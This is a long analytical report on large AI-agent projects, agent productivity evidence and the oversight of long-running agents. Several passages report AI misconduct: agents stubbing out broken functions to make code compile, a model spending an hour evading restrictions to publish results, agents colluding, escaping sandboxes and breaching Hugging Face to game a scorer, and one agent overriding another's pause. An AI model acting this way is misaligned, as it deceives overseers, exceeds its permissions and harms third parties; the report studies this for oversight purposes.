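Carlini tried hard to remove several of these limitations, but fixes and new features frequently broke something else. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler software LLVM, reviewed the code. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) reports that Lattner was generally impressed and considered it a competent textbook implementation.

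Carlini says the $20,000 was a fraction of what it would have cost him to write the compiler himself. The figure leaves out the time he spent on the tests. It also doesn't measure the compiler's economic value, since anyone who needs a C compiler can already use GCC for free.

### Moving Bun from Zig to Rust

Jarred Sumner created Bun in Zig, a programming language in which programmers manage memory themselves. Bun had bugs in which it released memory twice, too early or not at all, and Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes. Sumner explains in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that he had ruled out a rewrite because it would have stopped other work for a year. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and in May 2026 he tried the rewrite with a model that Anthropic had not yet released.

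The original had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, in 1,448 files. Sumner wanted a close translation with the same structure, so that his team would still understand the code. Bun's test suite is in TypeScript, so it could check the new version without changes. On one system, the suite has more than 60,000 tests with about 1.4 million checks.

The work went through five stages:

1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust. Claude wrote the result up as a guide. Agents then worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory, and Sumner read over both documents.
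2. Agents translated three files as a trial.
3. They translated the rest. For each file, one agent wrote the code, two others looked for faults, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the change but not the writer's reasoning, so that they wouldn't simply accept it.
4. They fixed about 16,000 compiler errors.
5. They ran the tests and repaired the failures until every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor.

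Sumner monitored the agents for most of the 11 days, and when something went wrong he changed their instructions instead of correcting the code. Two minutes into the full translation, agents began undoing each other's work with commands that affected the whole repository, so he prohibited those commands. Later, when told to make the code compile, they replaced broken functions with empty ones. He had the reviewers reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it. Before merging the new version on 14 May, he checked that the tests had really run.

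The merge was controversial. Four days later, in *Opinion on Bun's RIIR* (2026), a developer agreed with those calling the code "AI slop" and wrote that Bun had lost most of people's trust. The developer also thought it was probably too early to say whether the change was a good technical decision.

By July, Sumner knew of 19 things that had worked in the old version and broke in the new one, even though the new one had passed more than a million checks. The team had fixed all 19. One came from a line that looks almost the same in both languages. The Zig version called a function that updated a list, and it made that call inside a check. Rust removes that kind of check from the finished program, so the list stopped updating and a feature for reloading web pages broke. In another case, an agent had left a temporary value in place, which cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4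 million to about 270,000, fewer than some real projects needed.

The new version also fixed 128 bugs from the old one. In a test that packaged the same project 2,000 times, Bun used 0.6 gigabytes of memory, down from 6.7 in the old version. Claude Code has used the Rust version since 17 June. Willison (2026) found evidence of this in July, when his copy of Claude Code contained the label "Bun v1.4.0". The latest regular release was then 1.3.14, and other users could get the Rust version only as a preview. Prisma, which also runs software on the Rust version, said it had solved problems with memory and database connections.

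Bun is the strongest of these cases because people depend on the result. Sumner estimates that the work would have taken three engineers a year, but he also says his team would never have done it by hand, so the benefit is a more stable program rather than saved salaries. The $165,000 covers only the cost of using the model before the merge, not Sumner's time or the later fixes and 11 rounds of security review.

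### What the agents could work from

In three of the four projects, much of the human work was finished before the agents started. Bun's developers had decided what the program should do and had written tests for it. For the C compiler, the agents could copy GCC's behavior, and for the browser, they could follow published standards. The agents still had to do difficult engineering, but they could find out whether they had succeeded without asking anyone.

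OpenAI's product had no earlier version to imitate, so the engineers had to decide what it should do as they built it. At least three of them worked on it for five months, while one engineer worked on Bun for 11 days, though both projects involved about a million lines. Sumner also used a newer model, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of having a specification. Even so, the OpenAI team probably spent much of its time deciding what to build, and having an existing program to copy removes most of that work.

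### Two research questions without a test suite

Research often has no program that can check whether an agent has finished. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the main questions from two papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables has changed from what it was built to handle. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the agents' answers as conference reviewers would.

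Each question went to Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source harness that works with models from different companies. The agents had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and separate credits for experiments. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments without help from people. The research team stepped in three times: to patch a bug in the harness, to extend the deadline from five days to six, and to ask for a more readable draft.

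Both original authors rejected the papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own, but the agents gave up on those ideas after small, weak experiments. The persona agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried six approaches, abandoned all of them within 14 hours, and then argued instead that no such detector could exist. One author, Viet Nguyen, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

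The harness used a separate session to review each draft, and in fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance. The reviewer noticed many of the faults that the authors later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both agents stopped with more than half of the model budget unspent. The reviews may not have been a reliable check, though. Both papers were poor, so the experiment can't show whether the reviewer would have accepted a good one.

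Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, and the result was similar. This agent did find realistic data, but it spent all of its $3,000 in just over two days, before it properly tested its best idea.

The study covered only two questions, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Some of the lead researchers publicly doubt that AI will soon improve itself without limit, and they acknowledge that this view may have influenced the study. But bias is unlikely to explain the rejections, since the agents' own reviewer rejected the papers too. The results apply to models from mid-2026, and the team plans to test newer ones.

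A similar setup had worked for a software task. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026), an agent using OpenClaw with Opus 4.6, an older model, built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store, with one avoidable intervention by a person. Building the app was much easier than writing a research paper, but the agent's success suggests that the harness could support a project with many steps, and that the agents' judgment was the larger problem in the research.

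### How often people step in

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers six months of everyday coding agent use in the company's research division. People intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

The figure is hard to interpret because it doesn't show how much each intervention mattered. Researchers might have approved a command or replaced the agent's whole approach, and some may have stepped in when the agent would have succeeded anyway. OpenAI also used an AI agent to classify the sessions and left out those with uncertain outcomes.

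The figure does include ordinary work that nobody selected for publication, but it covers only tasks within a larger research program. OpenAI says that people still set the priorities and decide which ideas to pursue, and that very little of what the agents write is high-level planning.

### What published successes can't show

A success shows that something is possible, but not how often it works. If a company tries five ambitious projects, each with a 30% chance of success, there is an 83% chance that it will have at least one success to write about. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a developer can likewise submit many AI-written papers and announce only those that a conference accepts. Carlini is unusually open about earlier attempts. He says that Opus 4.5 produced a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project, and that earlier models could barely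 produce a working compiler. To estimate a failure rate, we would need companies to announce their projects before starting them and then report every result.

The accounts also leave out much of the human work. Sumner says his first discussion with Claude took three hours, but gives no total for the time he spent monitoring over 11 days. Lin's browser project ran for a week without steering, but only after he had revised the harness repeatedly. The years that other people spent writing Bun's tests, GCC and the web standards don't appear in any of the costs. A firm without such material would have to create it first, and none of these projects shows how long that would take.

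We also don't know how well the code will last. OpenAI's product was five months old when Lopopolo described it, and Bun's Rust version had been in the main repository for less than two months when Sumner published his account. Lopopolo says his team doesn't yet know how the structure of a program written entirely by agents will hold up over years. A useful test would be to have engineers who weren't involved add the same feature to the old and new versions of Bun, and compare how long they take and how many faults they introduce.

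## Has agent work at this scale raised economic output?

Nobody has measured what large agent projects, such as the new version of Bun, add to an economy. The available evidence comes from everyday use of AI tools, and most of it doesn't separate agents from other AI tools. More code is worth money only if it becomes software that people use and that is worth more than it cost to make. Developers with AI tools write far more code and release somewhat more software, but there is no sign yet that people use more new software as a result.

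### Time saved on a task

A randomised trial is the best way to find out whether AI changes how fast people work. In early 2025, METR asked 16 experienced open-source developers to list tasks from their own projects, then randomly allowed or barred AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with an uncertainty range of 2% to 39%. The developers overestimated AI's benefit to their speed by about 40 percentage points.

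METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In its February update, METR (2026) reports that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero, and METR considers the results unreliable because the developers who expected the most from AI often refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants also held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI.

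If developers leave out the tasks that AI speeds up most, a trial can miss most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks of equal length, and AI saves 10% of the time on 70 of them and 80% on the other 30. The average saving is 31%, but if the developer submits only the first 70, the trial measures 10%. METR therefore thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its estimates, but it can't say how much larger. Some developers also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to record the time spent on each task.

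Both trials measured the effect of allowing AI tools in general. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimates the effect of a single agent, using 5,305 Claude Code sessions by seven METR staff. A model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. The estimated speedup ranged from 1.5 to 13 times, depending on the person. METR treats this as a rough upper limit on the real gain. One reason to expect a smaller gain is that people give an agent the tasks it does well, including some they would never have done by hand.

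Such tasks create a gap between speed and value. An agent might build an interactive chart in ten minutes that would have taken a researcher two days, but the chart may hardly matter to the project. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but said their work was only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question. Even the lower figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could examine the public work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

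### More pull requests at one company

Companies can measure developers' output without asking them to stop using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company did not limit spending on AI tools. The average number of pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

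Part of that increase might have happened without AI. To allow for this, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they first used Cursor or Claude Code with the change among coworkers whose use of AI stayed the same. For example, if a developer's output rises by 60% while the coworkers' output rises by 20%, the estimated effect is 1.6/1.2, or a 33% gain. The researchers' preferred estimate, at the level of use in April 2026, is 1.46 times as many pull requests.

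The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Developers chose when to start and how heavily to use the tools, and someone with a lot to write may use AI more for that reason. Two other statistical methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet started, estimate gains of about 14% and 18%, but neither is statistically significant at the 5% level. He et al. think these methods understate a benefit that grows with use. The results also don't isolate the effect of agents, because developers counted as adopters when they first used either product, and Cursor can complete code as a person types.

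The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, which suggests that developers didn't raise the count by splitting each change into several pull requests, as people may do when a company makes a number its target. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain in pull requests. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests, but the data don't show whether developers were fixing old faults or new ones written by AI.

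The company also paid more for each pull request. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly Claude Code spending per developer rose from $42 to $856, or about $19 per pull request in the final month. This spending is still small compared with an engineer's salary. However, the load on each reviewer doubled, and the researchers had no measure of the extra code's value to the company or its customers.

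### From code to releases and users

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) looked at later stages of the work, closer to the customer. It studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, and distinguished three kinds of tool. Autocomplete suggests code as a person types. Interactive agents, such as Claude Code running on the developer's computer, edit code while the developer works with them. Autonomous agents take a task and return a finished pull request.

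The researchers matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer in the same week of the previous year, when fewer people had access to AI. The table shows the increase 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, relative to the developer's earlier output. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a release is a version packaged for users.

| Output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
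|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Repositories worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | No estimate |

The effects of the three kinds of tool add up to about 180% more commits but only 30% more releases. The 30% leaves out autonomous agents, because they can't publish a release themselves and the researchers couldn't isolate their contribution. So the study has no estimate of how much finished software autonomous agents add, and they are the tools most like the agents in this report's large projects.

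The rise in releases also differed by product. People who adopted Claude Code released 29% more, while those who adopted OpenAI's Codex released almost exactly as much as before, even though their commits rose by 94%. Claude Code may be better at getting work finished, or it may attract developers who were already more likely to finish their work.

A developer might also try a new tool at the start of a busy period, which would make the tool look more useful than it is. Demirer and colleagues tested for this bias using Docker, a popular program for packaging software that involves no AI. Developers who adopted Docker made 23% more commits in the long run, though Docker itself may have caused some of that increase. This bias could explain only a small part of the 109% rise in commits with interactive agents. The 20% rise in releases is less certain, because a bias of a few percentage points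 could account for much of it.

The researchers used app store data to check whether anyone used the additional software. New iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in early 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome browser extensions also increased, and new Android apps increased less sharply. But the total ratings or downloads that each month's new apps and extensions collected in their first three months did not rise in any of these stores.

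Many of the new apps had almost no users. During 2025, the share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the extra apps aren't giving people products that suit them better. I think this conclusion is slightly too strong. The share with at least ten ratings fell from about 21% to 14%, but the number of such apps still rises if the total number of new apps grows by more than half, and by April 2026 that total had at least doubled. More apps may have found a small audience, even though total use stayed flat.

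Downloads are an imperfect measure of value because a free app that saves a pharmacist an hour a day counts the same as one that somebody opens once. The app stores also leave out software that companies write for their own staff or sell to other businesses, which accounts for much of the money in software. The study can therefore rule out a boom in the use of new consumer apps, but not large gains inside companies.

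### Why the gains shrink on the way

Suppose coding takes up 30% of the time needed to deliver a project, and agents make it five times faster. If a share *s* of the work becomes *k* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

If coding takes 30% of a project's time and becomes five times faster, the whole project becomes 1.32 times faster (1/0.76). Even instant coding would make the project only 1.43 times faster, because the other 70% of the time is spent deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and releasing. Running more agents at once doesn't remove this limit if the same people still have to do all the other work.

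The true share of developers' time spent coding may be smaller. Dubach's blog post *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* cites Software.com data in which the median developer writes code for 52 minutes a day, about 11% of a working week. Making coding five times faster would speed up a developer's work overall by only 10%.

Extra code can also slow down the other stages. If review took 10% of the original project time and now takes twice as long because there is more code, the project in the first example becomes 1.16 times faster instead of 1.32. A harness that also tests the code can speed up a project much more than one that only writes it. If testing took another 30% of the original time and also becomes five times faster, the whole project becomes 1.92 times faster, assuming review time stays the same.

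Anthropic has reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) estimates from this that researchers' total output at least doubled, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the assumptions. Even in this favorable estimate, research output grew much less than the amount of code.

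Demirer and colleagues describe the loss at each stage with a formula from economics. They fitted it to the autocomplete results and estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. An elasticity of zero would mean that code and human effort are useful only in fixed proportions, like cars and drivers, and a high value would mean that more of one can easily make up for less of the other. If a stage receives *x* times as much material from the stage before it and people put in the same effort as usual, its output becomes

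*y* = (0.75*x*^(−3) + 0.25)^(−1/3)

times as large. Twice as much code then raises the next stage's output by 43%. However much code arrives, the output can't rise by more than 59%, because 0.25^(−1/3) is 1.59. There are five such steps between lines of code and releases in the study, and applying the formula at each of them gives a rise in releases of only about 9% even with unlimited code.

The formula is simplified and its two numbers are fitted to a handful of averages, so the 9% is only a rough guide. It still helps explain why the tools differ. Interactive agents raised releases by 20%, more than the formula allows for a tool that only writes code. Demirer and colleagues infer that agents also help with later stages, such as combining changes into pull requests, and they expect the losses to shrink as agents take over more of those stages.

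### What an accepted task costs

A firm deciding whether to use an agent also has to compare costs. Let *c* be the cost of one run, *r* the cost of having a person review it, and *q* the share of runs that the reviewer accepts. The agent needs 1/*q* runs on average to get one accepted, so an accepted task costs

(*c* + *r*) / *q*

If a run costs $4, a review costs $30 and half the runs are accepted, each accepted run costs $68. If the review costs $60, each accepted run costs $128. If a person could do the task for $100, the agent would be cheaper with the $30 review and more expensive with the $60 review, although the model and its price are the same.

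The calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, that the reviewer never accepts faulty work, and that a rejected attempt is worthless. An agent that fails a task often fails it again, so a firm might let it try once and have a person do the task if the reviewer rejects the result. The average cost is then *c* + *r* + (1 − *q*) × $100. A firm could also add a free automatic check that removes every bad attempt, so that a person reviews only the good one, at an average cost of *c*/*q* + *r*.

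| Method | Review costs $30 | Review costs $60 |
|---|---|---|
| A person does the task | $100 | $100 |
| Review every attempt and retry until one passes | $68 | $128 |
| One attempt, then a person does the rejected tasks | $84 | $114 |
| Automatic check first, then one review | $38 | $68 |

With $60 reviews, the automatic check almost halves the cost of retrying and makes the agent cheaper than a person. A cheaper model would help much less. Cutting the price of a run from $4 to $2 lowers the $128 cost to $124, while raising the acceptance rate from 50% to 75% lowers it to about $85.

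The comparison also depends on what the $100 includes. If reviewing the person's work would take another $60 of a colleague's time, the human total is $160 and the agent is cheaper even at $128. If the agent's accepted work later turns out to be faulty, the cost of repairing it counts toward the agent's total. A $300 repair on one accepted task in ten would add an average of $30 per accepted task.

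### Paid projects outside programming

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on a wider range of work than programming. It uses projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, in fields including architecture, product design, video, audio and data analysis. An agent receives the client's instructions and files. People compare its result with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

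Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests agents on 240 projects that took freelancers a median of 11.5 hours and had a median price of $200. When the benchmark came out, the best agent automated 2.5% of them. As of July 2026, the leading scores were 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 (38 projects), 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 (20 projects) and 6.3% for GPT-5.5 (15 projects).

This is rapid progress, though better models may account for only part of it. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that the newer models ran in Claude Code or Codex, with a desktop computer, more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. A second agent criticised each result, and the first revised it until the critic approved it or the budget ran out. The spending limit also rose from $30 per project in the original tests to $50, and to $150 for Fable 5.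 The Center for AI Safety says the critic improved results, but it didn't publish scores for the same models without the critic.

The scores don't yet imply large savings. If Fable 5 had spent its full $150 on every project, each acceptable result would have cost about $950, excluding the cost of checking it, compared with an average project price of $632.60 in the benchmark. The actual cost was lower because most projects finished below the limit. A client would also have to examine about six results to find one worth accepting. An agent could still save money if the client knew in advance which projects it does well. The early successes were mostly in audio editing, images such as logos, report writing and data retrieval.

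The agents' success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer, whereas in programming longer projects are harder for them. Agents can produce in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing a piece of music or trying out a video game, which a skilled person may do quickly. Dividing a song into shorter pieces won't help an agent that fails because it can't hear the melody.

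A better harness could help with some of the failures. In the original tests, 35.7% of failed projects were incomplete, for example because a video stopped too early, and 17.6% had file problems such as a corrupt or empty file. A harness can check for many of these faults automatically. The most common fault was poor-quality work, found in 45.6% of failed projects. These shares overlap because a project could have several faults.

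Tests of ordinary office work have had similar results. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) used tasks that staff at Epoch AI, a research institute, do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met an average of 65% of the grading criteria. A follow-up with newer models, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), reports that none of six models met the standard expected of an employee. A score of 65% can leave much more or less than a third of the work to do, depending on which criteria the agent missed. Fixing the formatting may take somebody only a few minutes, but they may have to start again if the agent failed at the part that requires understanding the project.

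These benchmarks also make the work easier because someone has already decided what to do. The Remote Labor Index leaves out projects that require talking to the client. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) compared it with two other tests of paid work. They concluded that the tasks in all three are too well defined and self-contained for high scores to imply that AI could automate whole professions.

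### Can other kinds of work become easier to check?

Work that can't be checked automatically may gain less from agents because people have to do the checking. A person can watch one 60-second advertisement in a minute, but if a harness makes fifty, someone has to watch them all. A coding harness can instead run its tests fifty times overnight.

A reliable AI judge would solve the problem. The Center for AI Safety built one that opens the files in professional software, and adjusted it until its pass rate on earlier models matched that of the human judges. It then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%, so at least 65% of the projects it accepted were below standard. In one project, GPT-5.5 had supplied an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator, while the 3D model it supposedly showed was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open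 and inspect the 3D model to notice this, and current agents lack that skill.

The best reply to this pessimism is that people can change the work to make checking easier. If a client supplied a room's measurements as data instead of a scanned drawing, a program could check every wall in the finished floor plan against them. A program could also check a music transcription by playing the written notes and comparing the sound with the recording. Software has so many automatic checks because programmers spent decades writing them, often for reasons unrelated to AI.

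Some evidence suggests that organisation matters. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, where the effect wasn't statistically significant. The newer repositories also used more modern technology. The benefit grew with experience, from about 1.5 times as many pull requests after three months to twice as many after nine. He and colleagues compare this with the computers that businesses bought from the 1970s to the 1990s, which raised productivity only once firms had reorganised their work and trained their staff.

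The growth over time could also come from better models. Demirer and colleagues studied people who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release. The effect on their output fell at first, then rose sharply when Opus 4.5 became available. Early users of autocomplete, whose model stayed the same, showed no such rise. He and colleagues couldn't separate the two explanations in their own data. The difference matters to firms because they can benefit from better models just by waiting, but they have to reorganise their work themselves.

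Redesign is also expensive. If an automatic check costs $20,000 to build and saves $30 per task, the firm needs about 670 similar tasks to recover the money. A company that processes invoices can easily reach that number, but an architect whose projects are all different would struggle to. Some work can't be checked early at all. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects such as improving a website's search ranking, because nobody can judge them until long after the work is finished. I expect large gains to come first in repetitive work with a clear standard of correctness, even outside software, and much later in work where each client wants something different.

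### Revenue and output

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes revenue growth at the leading AI companies in 2025 as historically fast, but this doesn't by itself show that economic output rose, because that revenue is a cost to their customers. Suppose a software firm starts paying an AI company $50,000 a year. If the firm's sales and staff don't change, the AI company has $50,000 more in income and the software firm has $50,000 less for wages or profit, but the economy has produced nothing extra. For total output to rise, the software firm has to sell more or better software, or make the same software with fewer people while those who leave produce something elsewhere.

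Revenue is still some evidence of value, since firms wouldn't keep paying for years for something that didn't help them. It is weaker evidence while firms are experimenting and many may not yet know their return. The company that He and colleagues studied gave its developers unlimited AI tools and a target to reach, so its rising bill reflects that policy as well as any return.

Client spending has the same limitation. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, reports that AI-related freelance projects have larger budgets and involve more work than others. This suggests that AI is creating some demand for people, although both companies benefit from that conclusion. A larger budget could pay for a better result or just a more complicated job.

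Counting only what people pay for AI is the opposite error, because many people use it for free or would pay more than they do. Economists call the difference between what something is worth to its users and what they pay consumer surplus. Stanford HAI estimates that the consumer surplus from generative AI in the United States had reached $172 billion a year by early 2026. But the estimate covers all uses of generative AI, including asking a chatbot for a recipe, and doesn't separate out the value of agents working on long projects.

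## What can people still oversee when agents work for hours?

An agent saves little labour if somebody has to approve everything it does. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions an hour and a person needs 20 seconds to read each one. Reading an hour of the agent's actions would take about 67 minutes, so one person couldn't keep up with a single agent, let alone the hundreds that Cursor ran at once. For longer work, instead of approving each action, people can read the plan before the agent starts, limit what it can access, interrupt it when something looks wrong, and judge the finished result.

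### How users supervise agents

Users move towards this kind of supervision as they gain experience, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). When Anthropic collected the data, in late 2025 and early 2026, Claude Code asked for approval of each action unless the user changed the settings. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, that had risen to more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn here is everything Claude does before it next stops.)

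Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users still watch the work and step in when needed. That is plausible, but Anthropic acknowledges that they may also interrupt more because they give Claude harder tasks. Many interruptions also have little to do with safety. In 32% of them the user supplied missing context or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

Most turns are also easy to watch, since the median lasts about 45 seconds. In early January 2026, only one turn in a thousand lasted more than about 45 minutes, though that threshold had been under 25 minutes three months before. People seem to supervise agents less as tasks get harder. Among agents built by Anthropic's customers, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Claude classified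 these actions and sometimes counted human involvement where there was none, so the true shares are probably lower.

An agent can also stop and ask the user a question. Claude Code did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. In 35% of these stops, it offered the user a choice between approaches. This lets a person make a real decision without reading every command, but only when the model recognises that it has reached one.

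Lopopolo's team at OpenAI, which had already handed most code review to agents, also lets them merge many of their own changes and bring in a person only when the work requires judgment. Few checks can block a merge. Lopopolo argues that with so much output, mistakes take little effort to correct and waiting holds up too much work, though he says the same policy would be irresponsible in a team that produced less. His argument works for a misplaced button, which another agent can fix the next day, but not for a change that leaks customers' data, because a later correction can't undo the leak.

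### How carefully people read approval requests

The main objection to removing approvals is that a person might catch a dangerous action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) tested how often people do. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, changed the text of one approval request to show a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier that reviews actions in Claude Code's auto mode.

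The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier blocked 89%. Anthropic's figures imply this breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring both the tester and the classifier to approve each command would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier stopped by itself. If the testers had been as likely to catch the commands the classifier missed as the ones it stopped, they would have caught about 16 of its 116 misses. They caught six, so a person who clicks through requests may be a particularly weak backup for the commands a classifier misses.

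Attention also fell during a session. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Even the early figure is low, so asking less often wouldn't necessarily make people careful.

The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so a developer whose own database was at risk might have read more closely. Anthropic also sells the product that came out ahead. But inattention seems common in real use too. In Anthropic's records, users approve 97% of requests to run an action, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks switched off. Most requests are harmless, which partly explains the high approval rate. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, though, so they do engage with larger questions.

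Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions where users approved actions by hand, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose the mode themselves, a model graded the harm, and the comparison covers only flagged sessions.

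### How dividing a project helps and harms oversight

Dividing a project into tasks gives people several points at which to check the work. They can reject a plan before the agents spend money on it, read a small change more easily than a large one, and stop between tasks without leaving something half built. If a fault appears later, the version history shows which change introduced it, and a log of decisions may show why. The high rejection rate for plans suggests that people at least review the plans. But users may reject a plan because they prefer another design, so the rate doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous plan.

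Dividing a project into tasks can also hide the combined effect of the changes. Suppose a company asks for better error reports and says that customer data must stay on its own servers. A planner creates three tasks. The first adds the failed request to each report, the second sends reports to an outside monitoring service, and the third removes an old filter that slows the program down. Each change looks sensible to someone who sees only that task, but together they send customers' details to another company.

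The reviewer needs to know about the restriction, which can disappear at several points. Salle and colleagues found that compaction omitted more than a third of users' instructions about what to leave alone. Delegation has a similar problem. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that a subagent receives the main agent's instruction where a user's request would normally appear. The tasks therefore "look fully authorized" to a monitor that sees only the subagent's session, even if the user would never have agreed to them. Anthropic checks the instruction when the main agent delegates it, while the user's original request is still available for comparison. It checks the subagent's actions again when the results come back, but then only adds a warning.

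It also becomes harder to tell who made a decision. During the Hugging Face breach, described below, one agent recognised that it shouldn't run unauthorised code on another company's systems and paused. A second agent told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline. Neither agent had permission to approve this. Someone reading only the first agent's log might mistake the second agent's message for an instruction from a person in charge.

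### Four incidents in 2026

In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described problems with an unreleased model that could work alone for very long periods. In one case, OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to the company's Slack, but the benchmark's instructions were to post them publicly on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when blocked, but this one spent an hour getting around the restrictions and published the results. In another case, it tried to recover private solutions that other systems had submitted for the same problem.

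OpenAI concluded that steps that each look acceptable can together produce a result nobody would have approved. It also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs. The company paused access, trained the model to retain instructions, and added a monitor that reads the whole run and can stop it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI rated those they missed as low severity. One of the missed actions was an attempt to stop every process the model had permission to stop on a machine. It failed only because it timed out, so the low rating partly reflects luck. Replaying known failures also gives little evidence about how the monitor would handle a new one.

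*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI published it on 20 July, the same day it discovered the break-in. The agents had been taking a test of hacking ability with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products have. They got out of their isolated environments, gained access to Hugging Face's servers, and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. An internal research model did most of this, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

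Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, studied the agents' records. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They recognised that the attack was out of scope but joined because it might help the group. They had also misunderstood the scorer, and OpenAI says the effort did not improve their scores.

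The test made the problem worse because many agents had an impossible task and no accepted way to say so. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident.

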